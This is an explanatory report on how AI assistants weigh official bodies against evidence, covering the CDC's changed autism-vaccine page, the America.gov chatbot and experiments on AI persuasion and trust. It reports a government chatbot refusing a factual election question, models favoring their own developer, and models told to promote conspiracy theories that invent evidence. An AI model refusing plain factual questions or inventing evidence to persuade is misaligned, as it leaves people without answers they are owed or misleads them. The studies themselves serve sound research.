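An assistant may also treat its own developer too kindly. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how favorably companies' models responded to news stories about their own maker and about other companies. It found that some systems play down their creators' controversies. On its scale, 1 means a model always favors its own company and never favors the others, 0 means no difference, and −1 means the reverse. xAI's models scored 0.15, which is far below 1, but only an extremely biased model would score near 1.

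Such a bias can come from a system prompt as well as from training. *Corporate Loyalty* reports that an xAI executive acknowledged a change to Grok's system prompt aimed at "sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Such a change affects which sources a model relies on for every user at once.

*Value Leakage* (2026) found smaller and inconsistent effects in forecasts. It asked models how likely it was that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035, and varied the company mentioned in a post on the subject. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher when the post mentioned its developer, Anthropic. GPT-5.5 showed no difference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's probability was about 3.9% lower for Google.

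### Asking models whom they trust

Nobody appears to have published a systematic set of current models' own ratings of real governments and agencies, or compared such ratings with the institutions' track records. The closest studies test how well models imitate human opinion by having them answer as if they were particular members of the public. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) includes questions about confidence in the government, parliament and civil service, and *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) includes the WHO, the IMF and the United Nations.

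Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, measured models' trust directly, but in people rather than institutions. They described managers, babysitters, loan applicants and others to five models from OpenAI and Google, varying each person's competence, benevolence and integrity. The models treated these three qualities more separately than human participants did, who tended to form one overall impression of a person. If this carried over to institutions, a model could regard an agency as competent but self-serving. However, the descriptions stated each person's qualities, whereas an assistant has to work out an agency's qualities from its record.

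A model's stated ratings might also not match its behavior. Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models directly which of two invented sources was more credible, and compared the replies with the models' choices when the sources conflicted. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction. For example, two models sided with younger people when their claims conflicted with those of older people, but rated the older people as more credible when asked.

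## What should an assistant say when an official body contradicts the evidence?

An assistant should state what the evidence supports, tell the user that the official body disagrees, and explain how the disagreement arose. This is fairly easy once the assistant knows the body is wrong. But official bodies also change their advice when they learn something new, and an assistant trained on the old advice may mistake the correction for an error.

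### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until 19 November 2025, the CDC said on its *Autism and Vaccines* page that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism, and that nobody had found a link with any vaccine ingredient. That day the agency replaced the text. It now begins the page by calling the statement that vaccines don't cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that studies haven't ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause it. It adds that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link. The CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk. In a footnote, it explained that the heading remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and physician whose support Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had needed to become health secretary.

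The health department justified the change by citing the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure that the information they publish is objective and of good quality. It argued that the old statement went further than the studies did, and that agencies had made it "to prevent vaccine hesitancy". However, CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* reports that CDC officials said political appointees had devised the change without input from the agency's specialists. Kennedy later said he had ordered it himself.

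Medical societies objected immediately. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) cited more than 40 high-quality studies, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, that found no link between vaccines and autism. The Hill's *CDC reverses its stance on vaccine autism link* (2025) quotes similar statements from the American Medical Association and an association of state health officials.

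The CDC edited the page again in July 2026, but only to replace the footnote about Cassidy. According to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026), Cassidy accepted the edit as a sign of good faith and agreed to support the nominee for CDC director, but still called the page wrong. NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reports that the edited page still cited a 2010 hepatitis B vaccine study that its publisher had retracted in May for "fundamental methodological flaws".

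### What the studies can and can't rule out

The evidence is strongest for the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, which a fraudulent 1998 study, later retracted, had linked to autism. In 2019 Anders Hviid and his colleagues published a study of 657,461 children born in Denmark between 1999 and 2010. Children who had received the MMR vaccine were diagnosed with autism at 0.93 times the rate of those who had not (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). The study can't prove that the effect is exactly zero, but it makes an increase of more than about 2% unlikely. About 1% of the children had a diagnosis, so a 2% increase would mean about one extra case per 5,000 children.

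The CDC's new page discounts such studies because they are observational and may overlook vulnerable children. A randomized trial would mean withholding a vaccine that works, so observational studies are the best that researchers can ethically do. Hviid's team also looked separately at children with autistic siblings and found no increased risk.

The department has a better argument about the vaccines given in a child's first year. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. A federal review in 2021 left that judgment unchanged. FactCheck.org, in *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, accepts that researchers have not tested every vaccine individually. But they have tested the main ways vaccines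 might cause autism, including through the preservative thimerosal, the number of vaccines a child receives, and the aluminum in some vaccines. In July 2025 Hviid and his colleagues published a study of more than 1.2 million Danish children that again found no link between aluminum in vaccines and autism.

The CDC cites one of that study's supplementary figures as grounds for concern. Among children born between 2007 and 2018, the risk of Asperger's syndrome rose by 67% for each extra milligram of aluminum. But the researchers made more than 540 secondary comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would make about 27 of them statistically significant, so the supplement was likely to contain an alarming result.

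Further down the same page, the CDC contradicts the claim that authorities ignored studies supporting a link. It says the Institute of Medicine considered a study that had found an association but discounted it because it lacked an unvaccinated comparison group.

The department's statement that studies have not ruled out a link between vaccines and autism is harder to fault, because no study can exclude a very small effect. But the department could have written this whether or not vaccines cause autism, so the statement's likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should hardly change anyone's mind. Psychiatry professor David Mandell told FactCheck.org that nobody has proved that driving during pregnancy doesn't cause autism either.

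Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's own research effort had produced no evidence of a link by August 2026. Kennedy would have had every reason to announce such evidence, so the lack of an announcement is modest evidence against a link, though the research may be unfinished. A positive finding from the department would be more informative.

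### Three answers to a parent

Suppose a parent tells an assistant that the CDC says vaccines might cause autism, and asks whether that is true.

| Policy | Answer |
|---|---|
| Repeat the agency | Possibly. The CDC says studies have not ruled it out. |
| List both sides | The CDC considers the question open, while the main medical societies say there is no link. |
| State the evidence and explain the change | No. Large studies have found no link. The health secretary ordered the CDC to change its page, which cites no new study that concluded otherwise. |

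The first two answers accurately report what people have said, but both would leave the parent thinking the evidence is roughly balanced. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of how models come to flatter their users, includes a very similar example, in which a user has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. The researchers class a reply that calls the science "complex and still debated" as clearly sycophantic, because it treats a settled question as contested. The reply they consider well calibrated states the consensus and adds that the original study was fraudulent.

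Many parents are unsure whether the MMR vaccine causes autism and may be open to a clear answer. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* reports that 61% of parents had come across the false claim that scientists have proved it does. Fewer than 5% of adults thought the claim was definitely true, and most chose "probably true" or "probably false".

### A good answer

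An assistant could reply to the parent like this:

> No. Researchers have looked for a link between vaccines and autism for more than 25 years and haven't found one. The evidence is strongest for the MMR vaccine. In a Danish study of more than 650,000 children, those who had it were no more likely to be diagnosed with autism than those who hadn't. Studies of thimerosal and of the aluminum in vaccines haven't found a link either. Not every infant vaccine has been tested on its own, but there is no good evidence that any of them causes autism. The CDC's website used to say the same. In November 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ordered a change, and it now says that studies haven't ruled out a link. His department says the old wording claimed more than the studies had shown. But no study can rule out every possible effect, and the new page doesn't cite any sound study that found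 a link. CDC officials have said that the agency's own experts weren't consulted. For now, I'd check what the CDC says about vaccine safety against another source, such as the American Academy of Pediatrics. Other CDC information can still be reliable. Its measles counts, for example, come from state health departments, and you can compare them with the states' own figures. If you're deciding about a particular vaccine, I can go through its known side effects and what it protects against if you tell me which one it is and how old your child is.

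The answer starts with "No" because the remaining doubt is too small to matter to a parent. "There is no evidence of a link" would be weaker, since people also say that about questions nobody has studied. The answer names one large study so that the parent can look it up. It doesn't mention the AAP's total of 40 studies, partly because some of them use the same Danish records and so aren't independent.

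Saying that researchers have not tested every vaccine separately for a link with autism is accurate, and it protects the assistant's credibility. A parent who opens the CDC's page will find the quotation from the Institute of Medicine. If the assistant had said that every vaccine had been thoroughly tested for such a link, the parent would notice the exaggeration and might doubt the rest of the answer.

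The second paragraph sticks to what the assistant can support. It states as fact that Kennedy ordered the change, because he has confirmed it. The claim that the agency's experts had no part in the change comes from CDC officials, so the paragraph attributes it to them. It also gives the department's reason and explains why it is weak. It doesn't speculate about Kennedy's motives, because the assistant doesn't know them and the parent has no need for that information.

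The CDC's critics differ on how far to trust its other work. In CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, the vaccine expert Paul Offit says Kennedy is using the agency to promote his own views, and asks, "So why should you trust it?" Debra Houry, the CDC's former chief medical officer, says she wouldn't trust its information on autism. Houry's narrower judgment is better calibrated. Political appointees wrote the autism page, but a reader can infer little from that about the staff who compile measles counts. Other vaccine pages are harder to judge because the same appointees could rewrite them, so the assistant's answer recommends a second source for those.

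The American Academy of Pediatrics takes some money from vaccine makers, as Kennedy has pointed out. This is one more reason for the assistant to base its conclusion on published studies rather than on the academy's endorsement.

The full answer is too long for someone who asks whether vaccines cause autism without mentioning the CDC. The first paragraph and one sentence about the changed page would be enough. That sentence is worth including because anyone who checks the answer on the CDC's site will find that the site contradicts it.

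### The vaccine schedule is a different kind of dispute

In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children, using Denmark's schedule as a model. By March, 29 states and Washington, D.C. no longer fully followed the agency's schedule. The AAP and other medical groups sued, and that month Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, temporarily blocked the changes, as Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reports.

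The government appealed, and in August President Trump signed an order recommending fewer vaccines for most children, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul* reports that in September a federal judge in California allowed a group of states to continue a separate challenge. At a 6 October hearing, appeals judges questioned the basis of the part of Murphy's order on Kennedy's appointments to a vaccine advisory committee, and one said he couldn't tell what authority that part rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

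Murphy's ruling concerned the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. It is evidence that the department skipped required steps, but not that children need the vaccines it dropped. Some lawyers also dispute the ruling, including Turley (2026), who notes in *Murphy's Law* that the Supreme Court had already rebuked Murphy twice over immigration cases. An assistant shouldn't cite the ruling as if it settled a medical question, and it should check the case's current status before describing the vaccine schedule.

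An assistant should also be less firm about the vaccine schedule than about autism. A recommendation depends on facts about a disease and on how much protection is worth the cost and trouble, and competent countries reach different conclusions. A shorter list is not absurd in itself, since Denmark uses one and its health agency is hardly captured. The better objection is that Denmark differs from the United States. Techdirt reports a Danish official's point that Denmark has free universal health care and fewer serious outcomes from the diseases it doesn't vaccinate against. If a parent asks which schedule to follow, the assistant should describe what the CDC and the AAP each recommend, explain how the two countries differ, and suggest asking the child's doctor about particular vaccines.

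If the parent only wants to know which vaccines a school requires, none of this matters, because state law decides. *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (Totenberg and Hopz, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the Court turned down a parent in Maine who wanted a religious exemption from the state's required vaccines. An assistant should state the state's requirements plainly, whatever it thinks of the state's health department.

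### The government's own chatbot

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, an assistant meant to give "simple answers only from official government sources". *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the government built it with help from Google's Gemini and from Grok. The assistant is an example of a policy of repeating official bodies, but its answers were not always the ones the administration might have wanted.

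On the first day, the US government's new AI chatbot told a user who asked about widespread fraud in the 2020 election that official assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome. President Trump still maintains that he won. The next day, the chatbot replied to the same question that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections". It was unclear whether officials had changed its settings, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) found that some users got answers while others got refusals. The chatbot continued to contradict the president about inflation, citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics to show that prices had not risen at a record rate under President Biden.

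America.gov could contradict the president because other parts of the government had kept records that he could not easily rewrite. An assistant that relies only on official sources is therefore safer when those sources are separate. It has much less protection on vaccines and autism, because Kennedy, the health secretary, controls the agencies it would normally cite. For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026), Céline Gounder, a physician and CBS News correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. Its answers cited agencies that Kennedy runs, and she found that it got some things right and others wrong.

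Refusing to answer is worse than giving a calibrated answer. Who won the 2020 election is a fact found in official records, but calling the question "commentary" suggests that the answer is a matter of opinion.

### ChatGPT and the measles vaccine

ChatGPT, which can draw on any source, did fairly well in an informal test at the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics (CHIBE). In *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*, Ross (2026) reports that the chatbot strongly recommended vaccination and cited the CDC's advice to give children two doses, which are 97% effective at preventing measles. ChatGPT also departed from the CDC's position on autism, saying that the best available evidence shows the vaccine doesn't cause it. A calibrated assistant should treat an agency this way when it is right on one question and wrong on another.

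ChatGPT did less well when the testers asked for important papers on the MMR vaccine's health risks. It said it would separate papers documenting real adverse effects from those that later work had contradicted or a journal had retracted, but it listed no papers. Researchers have measured real risks from the vaccine, such as a small chance of a seizure caused by fever. A parent who suspects that experts hide the risks would take the lack of papers as confirmation.

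CHIBE's test was small, and the measles vaccine is an easy subject because the evidence is strong. An older, larger test gave worse results. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that in February 2025, researchers put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots and found about half of the answers inaccurate or incomplete. Vaccines were among the chatbots' best subjects, but the researchers still rated 22% of those answers problematic, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The chatbots declined to answer only 2 of the 250 questions. Today's models are much stronger, so these error rates are out of date.

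### When the new advice is right

Health agencies and medical societies often change their advice, usually for good reasons. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents not to give peanuts to children under three who were at high risk of allergies. It withdrew the advice in 2008 for lack of evidence. A British trial of 640 high-risk infants, published in 2015, found that 17% of those who avoided peanuts had a peanut allergy by age five, compared with 3% of those who ate them regularly. In 2017 a panel sponsored by the US National Institutes of Health recommended giving peanut-containing food to infants at the highest risk as early as four to six months.

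An assistant that had learned the 2000 advice might have concluded in 2017 that officials were contradicting the evidence. But allergy specialists wrote the new advice, the panel could point to a trial that anyone could read, and specialists elsewhere moved in the same direction. None of this is true of the CDC's autism page, so the two cases are only superficially similar.

Today's models often fail to identify the current advice. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared successive versions of medical guidelines and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about the differences. Each question offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15%.

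Models were less accurate on newer guidelines, but the decline was gradual, with no sharp drop at their training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that new advice appears in fewer documents, while older advice has had years to accumulate citations. If so, a model may have been trained on the latest guideline and still give the older advice. When a question asked what an older guideline had recommended and gave its year, models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current advice. They therefore can't reliably tell a user what an agency changed or when.

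Search tools changed accuracy by only −3% to +14%. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do better. Still, before telling a user that an agency is wrong, an assistant should open both versions of the advice, read the agency's reason for the change, and check the dates, instead of relying on memory alone for what the agency used to say.

### Could the assistant be the one that is wrong?

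The most serious worry about letting an assistant contradict an agency is that even a fairly careful assistant could raise more false alarms than real ones, because agencies rarely change their advice for bad reasons. Suppose an agency changes its advice 100 times, 90 times for good reasons and 10 times for bad ones. An assistant objects to 8 of the 10 bad changes but also to 9 of the 90 good ones. Only 8 of its 17 objections are right, and in the other 9 cases it has told users to ignore better advice than its own. Users who already dislike the agency may find those mistaken objections especially convincing.

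The assistant may also be wrong about the evidence. If vaccines caused some rare harm that the whole medical profession had missed, a model trained on the profession's writing would probably miss it too.

This is a good argument for following an agency's new advice by default, but not in every case, because an assistant can raise its standard for objecting. If it detected the same 8 bad changes but objected to only 1 of the 90 good ones, 8 of its 9 objections would be right. It could do this by requiring several signs that don't depend on its own medical judgment, such as that the agency cites no new evidence for the change, that the agency's own specialists had no part in it, or that competent bodies that examined the evidence themselves still disagree. All of these signs were present in the CDC's case, and a reader with no medical training could have checked them within a few days.

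An assistant shouldn't rely on a single sign to judge whether an official change is justified. Political appointees can order a correction that specialists were too slow to make, and outside bodies can be slow to accept new evidence. When the signs conflict, the assistant should say that it isn't sure. If Kennedy's department published a large, sound study that found a link, and other researchers confirmed it, the assistant would have to revise its answer about autism, even if many older pages contradicted the new finding.

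### The same standard for other governments

An assistant would be biased if it applied this standard only to Kennedy's health department. At the summit where he discussed AI in September 2026, Kennedy said that when somebody claims a vaccine will prevent infection and transmission, "A.I. may say it actually doesn't do that." Officials under President Biden had made such claims about COVID-19 vaccines. In March 2021, CDC director Rochelle Walensky said on television that the agency's data suggested that "vaccinated people do not carry the virus". The agency had just published a study of nearly 4,000 health care and other frontline workers in which full vaccination reduced infections by 90%. That was an excellent result, but some vaccinated people were still infected. The CDC qualified Walensky's remark within days. In July, Biden told an audience they wouldn't get COVID if they were vaccinated.

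An assistant answering questions in April 2021 should have corrected Walensky, the CDC's director, just as it should now correct the autism page. It could have said that the vaccines made infection much less likely, that she had overstated the findings of the agency's own study, and that nobody yet knew how often vaccinated people spread the virus. It also shouldn't have said that the vaccines did nothing to prevent infection, because they did protect against it at the time, although that protection weakened as new variants spread.

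An official body can contradict the evidence even when no political appointee has rewritten its advice, as happened in Japan. In June 2013 the health ministry stopped actively recommending the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancers, after reports of chronic pain and other symptoms in girls who had received it. A short pause to investigate was reasonable, but the ministry didn't resume its recommendation until April 2022, and the share of girls who got the vaccine fell from about 70% to under 1%. During those years, a survey of about 30,000 young women in Nagoya found no link between the vaccine and 24 reported symptoms, and a WHO advisory committee warned that policy based on weak evidence could cause real harm.

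The right answer to a Japanese parent would have changed during those nine years, even though the ministry's position didn't. In the summer of 2013, an assistant should have reported the pause and said the ministry was looking into the symptoms. By 2018, it should have said that the ministry still wasn't recommending the vaccine, that large studies had not found the suspected harm, and that girls of the eligible age could still get it free.

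## Do AI answers change how much people trust institutions?

AI answers can slightly raise people's trust in an official process or account, but only a few experiments have measured this, and none has shown that the gain lasts. The same answers more reliably change what people believe about particular claims.

Belief in a claim and trust in an institution can move in opposite directions. A parent who learns from an assistant that vaccines don't cause autism may also learn that the CDC's page treats a link as possible, and trust the agency less. So a study that measures only beliefs can't show how trust changed. Most research on chatbot persuasion measures beliefs or political opinions, and when it measures trust, it is usually trust in AI.

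### Rumors before the 2024 election

The largest experiment on trust in an official process took place around the US presidential election of November 2024. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested "prebunking", which means refuting a false claim before people come across it. Between 24 October and 4 November, 5,432 registered voters took part through the polling company YouGov. A randomly chosen group got material refuting rumors about voter fraud or errors in voter rolls, such as the claim that thousands of dead people were still registered. The others got material on neutral subjects, such as making a plan to vote.

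In both groups, about nine in ten people talked to a chatbot and the rest read an article. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the articles and the chatbot's replies, using background facts mainly from the federal agency that helps protect election systems. Everyone then read two real articles that promoted the rumors.

The voters rated, from 0 to 10, their confidence that ballots in the national election would be accurately cast and counted. This is close to trust in an institution's statements, since an official election result is a statement that could be wrong. Average confidence started at about 7, and the refutations raised it by 0.16 points compared with the neutral material. The gain was largest among Republicans (0.25 points), who started at 5.8, compared with 8.4 for Democrats. Belief in the rumors, also rated from 0 to 10, fell by 0.32 points.

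YouGov surveyed 4,385 of the same people again between 11 and 15 November, after the election. The effect on belief in the rumors was still clear, at 0.20 points. The estimated effect on trust had fallen to 0.08 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.21, so the gain may have disappeared or may not have faded at all.

Linegar and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the winner effect, the jump in Republicans' confidence in the count after Trump won. The jump was several times larger than the effect of the refutations, but it happened in both groups. By itself, it would make a difference between the groups harder to detect without shrinking it. It would shrink the difference if, for example, many Republicans in both groups ended up near the top of the scale.

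The refutations did not significantly change people's confidence that officials would count their own ballot or their county's ballots correctly. That makes sense, because the rumors were about statewide and national results. People also became less likely to believe related rumors that their material hadn't covered, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 after the election.

The extra trust was probably justified, since researchers have found little evidence of significant fraud in recent American elections. But the gain was small, even though the material dealt directly with the subject and people saw it days before the vote, when they had good reason to pay attention.

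### Conspiracy theories about two shootings

In July 2024 a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally, and in September 2025 another killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment within 11 days of each shooting. They analyzed the answers of US adults who suspected a conspiracy, 472 in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk experiment. About half talked to Google's Gemini, which had instructions to argue them out of the theory. The others either read a list of 15 facts with sources or chatted with Gemini about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

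The conversations about the shootings averaged about seven minutes. In both experiments, they lowered people's belief in their own theory by about 7 points out of 100 compared with the chat about pets. They also lowered it by about 6 points more than the list of facts did.

The researchers also asked how much people trusted the official explanation, and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100. After the Trump shooting, the conversations raised this trust by 2.4 points compared with the chat about pets, which could easily have been chance. After the Kirk shooting, they raised it by 5.1 points, a clear effect. But compared with the list of sourced facts, they raised it by only 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The conversations were clearly better than the list at changing beliefs, but not at changing trust.

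Costello and colleagues suggest that trust didn't rise after the Trump shooting because there was no clear official explanation to trust. Investigators hadn't established a motive, and the director of the Secret Service resigned over the agency's failure while the experiment was running. An answer that increased trust in officials that week would have been hard to justify, even though it might have been persuasive. In 34 conversations, the model also generated the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered, which contradicted the official account.

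Nobody knows how long the gain in the Kirk experiment lasted, because the follow-up surveys asked about conspiracy beliefs, not trust in the official explanation. Two months after the first Trump shooting, people who had argued with the model had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden from most people. A month after the Kirk experiment, 872 people answered questions about a different shooting, at a church in Michigan, and the earlier conversations made no clear difference to their suspicions.

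These conversations seem to work mainly through the evidence they contain. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of such conversations at a time in two experiments with 2,193 US adults. The conversations still worked when the researchers halved the length of the replies, announced that the AI would try to change people's minds, or replaced the dialogue with a single tailored message. They became much less effective only when the AI had to persuade without facts or arguments. The experiments didn't test trust in institutions, but if it works the same way, an assistant would change more minds by explaining how an agency collects its figures than by vouching for the agency.

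### Chatbots compared with web search

In both of those projects, the model was instructed to refute something. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied a more ordinary use in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. They asked 1,147 UK residents to research two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and others used a search engine. Afterwards, both groups believed more true statements and fewer false ones, and they improved by almost the same amount. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes and the search engine users about 20.

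Before and after the research, participants also rated statements such as "I TRUST politicians to tell the truth about immigration". Similar statements covered the mainstream media, experts, the internet and AI systems, and each had a version about distrust. Researching a subject did not clearly change trust. The estimate was a slight increase, but its interval included zero. The chatbots had about the same effect as the search engines.

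This is weak evidence that chatbots don't change trust in institutions. The researchers analyzed all five targets of trust together, so the combined result might have shown no change even if people had come to trust experts more and politicians less. None of the statements named an agency, a court or a statistical office. Web search is still the right comparison for judging the effect of assistants, because someone who doesn't ask a chatbot will often search the web instead.

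| Experiment | People | What they rated | Change in trust straight afterward | Change in trust later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election rumors | 5,432 US voters | Confidence in the national count, 0–10 | +0.16 | +0.08 after one to three weeks, not distinguishable from zero |
| Trump shooting | 472 US adults who suspected a conspiracy | Trust in the official explanation, 0–100 | +2.4, not distinguishable from zero | Not measured |
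| Kirk shooting | 1,042 US adults who suspected a conspiracy | Trust in the official explanation, 0–100 | +5.1 | Not measured |
| Chatbot or web search | 1,147 UK residents | Trust in politicians, media, experts, the internet and AI, 1–7 | No clear change, and no difference between the two tools | Not measured |

### Arguing people into a conspiracy theory

A model can also persuade people of things that aren't true. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against.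 The standard version had similar effects in both directions.

One participant was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. After a conversation in which an AI model presented a lot of invented evidence, their confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after the researchers had the model correct its false claims. Corrections generally worked well, lowering belief by 19 points in the first experiment and leaving people more doubtful of the theory than at the start.

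These experiments measured trust in AI, not in governments or agencies. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the model had argued for a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 when it had argued against one. Users evidently can't rely on their impression of a conversation to tell whether a model has misled them. Many popular conspiracy theories accuse a government of serious deception, so people who come to believe one probably trust that government less, but the experiments can't show by how much.

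In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief rose by only 4.6 points when the model argued for a theory, while its arguments against theories worked about as well as before. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't, and often argued against the theory instead.

But the instruction didn't remove the effect entirely, because a model can mislead people with true statements. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5 to 12 points across the first three experiments. An assistant could unfairly lower trust in a health agency in the same way, by describing each approved drug that manufacturers later withdrew for safety reasons without mentioning how rare such withdrawals are.

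The fourth experiment compared newer models under instructions that allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and lowered belief by 14 points. These results show what a company or malicious user could deliberately do with a model, but they don't measure the effect of answers to ordinary questions.

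### When people think the assistant is biased

An assistant has less influence on people who think it favors the other political party. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the economists' view over three rounds of conversation. Some people first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward sources that favor the other party. The strongest version of the warning also showed a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

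Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 with the strongest warning, a 28% smaller effect (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The strongest warning also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. People who had read it stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more. The warning worked on both Democrats and Republicans, with no significant difference between them.

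Because ChatGPT was arguing for the expert view, the warning made people less likely to correct a mistake. A suspicious user would probably react the same way if an assistant accurately told them that an agency's figures were sound. The experiment didn't measure trust in economists, so it can't show whether people who thought ChatGPT was biased also lost trust in the experts it agreed with.

Warnings can also protect people from manipulation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a more general warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans: that companies or users can tell a model to persuade, and that it may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's political opinions by an estimated 48%, though that percentage depends on how the results are averaged. On a 100-point scale,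 opinions changed by an average of about 8 points without the warning, and the warning reduced the change by about 2 points.

The three studies of warnings had different results on whether warnings lower trust in AI itself. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found a small one of 0.10 standard deviations. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 384 people who read about the risks of using AI for health information rated their trust in it at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 among 116 people who hadn't, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The studies used different warnings and different questions about trust, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

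### People who ask AI about their health

US adults who ask AI for health advice at least once a week are more likely than those who never do to believe the myth that scientists have proved the MMR vaccine causes autism. In a KFF survey of 2,480 adults in May 2026, 35% of the weekly users thought this was definitely or probably true, compared with 20% of those who never asked AI for health advice. The link remained after KFF controlled for age, race and ethnicity, education and political party.

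KFF asked each person only once, so the poll can't show whether chatbots spread the myth or people believed it before they started to use AI. Some may have turned to a chatbot because they already distrusted doctors and health agencies. Others may believe the myth for a reason that also makes them more likely to use AI, such as having no doctor to ask. In an earlier poll, in March, KFF found that 18% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was that they had no regular health care provider, and 19% said they couldn't afford to see one.

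Lacking a trusted health care provider probably explains only a small part of the gap. According to KFF's *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider Are More Likely to Endorse Vaccine Myths* (2026), 39% of adults without such a provider believed the claim, versus 24% of those with one. If weekly AI users were 20 percentage points more likely than non-users to lack a trusted provider, that would account for about 3 of the 15 points between the two groups.

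Social media use could explain more. Of people who used social media for health information every week, 37% believed the claim, compared with 16% of those who never did. If half of the weekly AI users also used social media for health information every week, and none of the people who didn't use AI did, that alone could produce a gap of about 10 points. The real overlap might be larger or smaller, and KFF doesn't list social media use among the factors it took into account.

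The answers chatbots give make a direct effect less likely. In the University of Pennsylvania's test, for example, ChatGPT rejected a link with autism. Anyone who regularly got that answer should, if anything, become less likely to believe the claim. But some users may ask leading questions or get worse answers from other models, so an effect in either direction is possible. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to use a chatbot for health questions and compare their beliefs with those of people who didn't.

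The poll is also weak evidence about trust in institutions. The CDC now treats a link as possible, so a person who leans toward believing the claim might trust the agency more than someone who rejects it.

### Does candor about failure cost trust?

An assistant that describes an institution honestly will sometimes have to mention the institution's mistakes. If this destroyed trust in good institutions, people who see trust as a public good would have a reason to keep the mistakes quiet. The best evidence comes from experiments with human communicators, which suggest that openness about risks and uncertainty reduces trust only a little, but that news of actual failure reduces it more.

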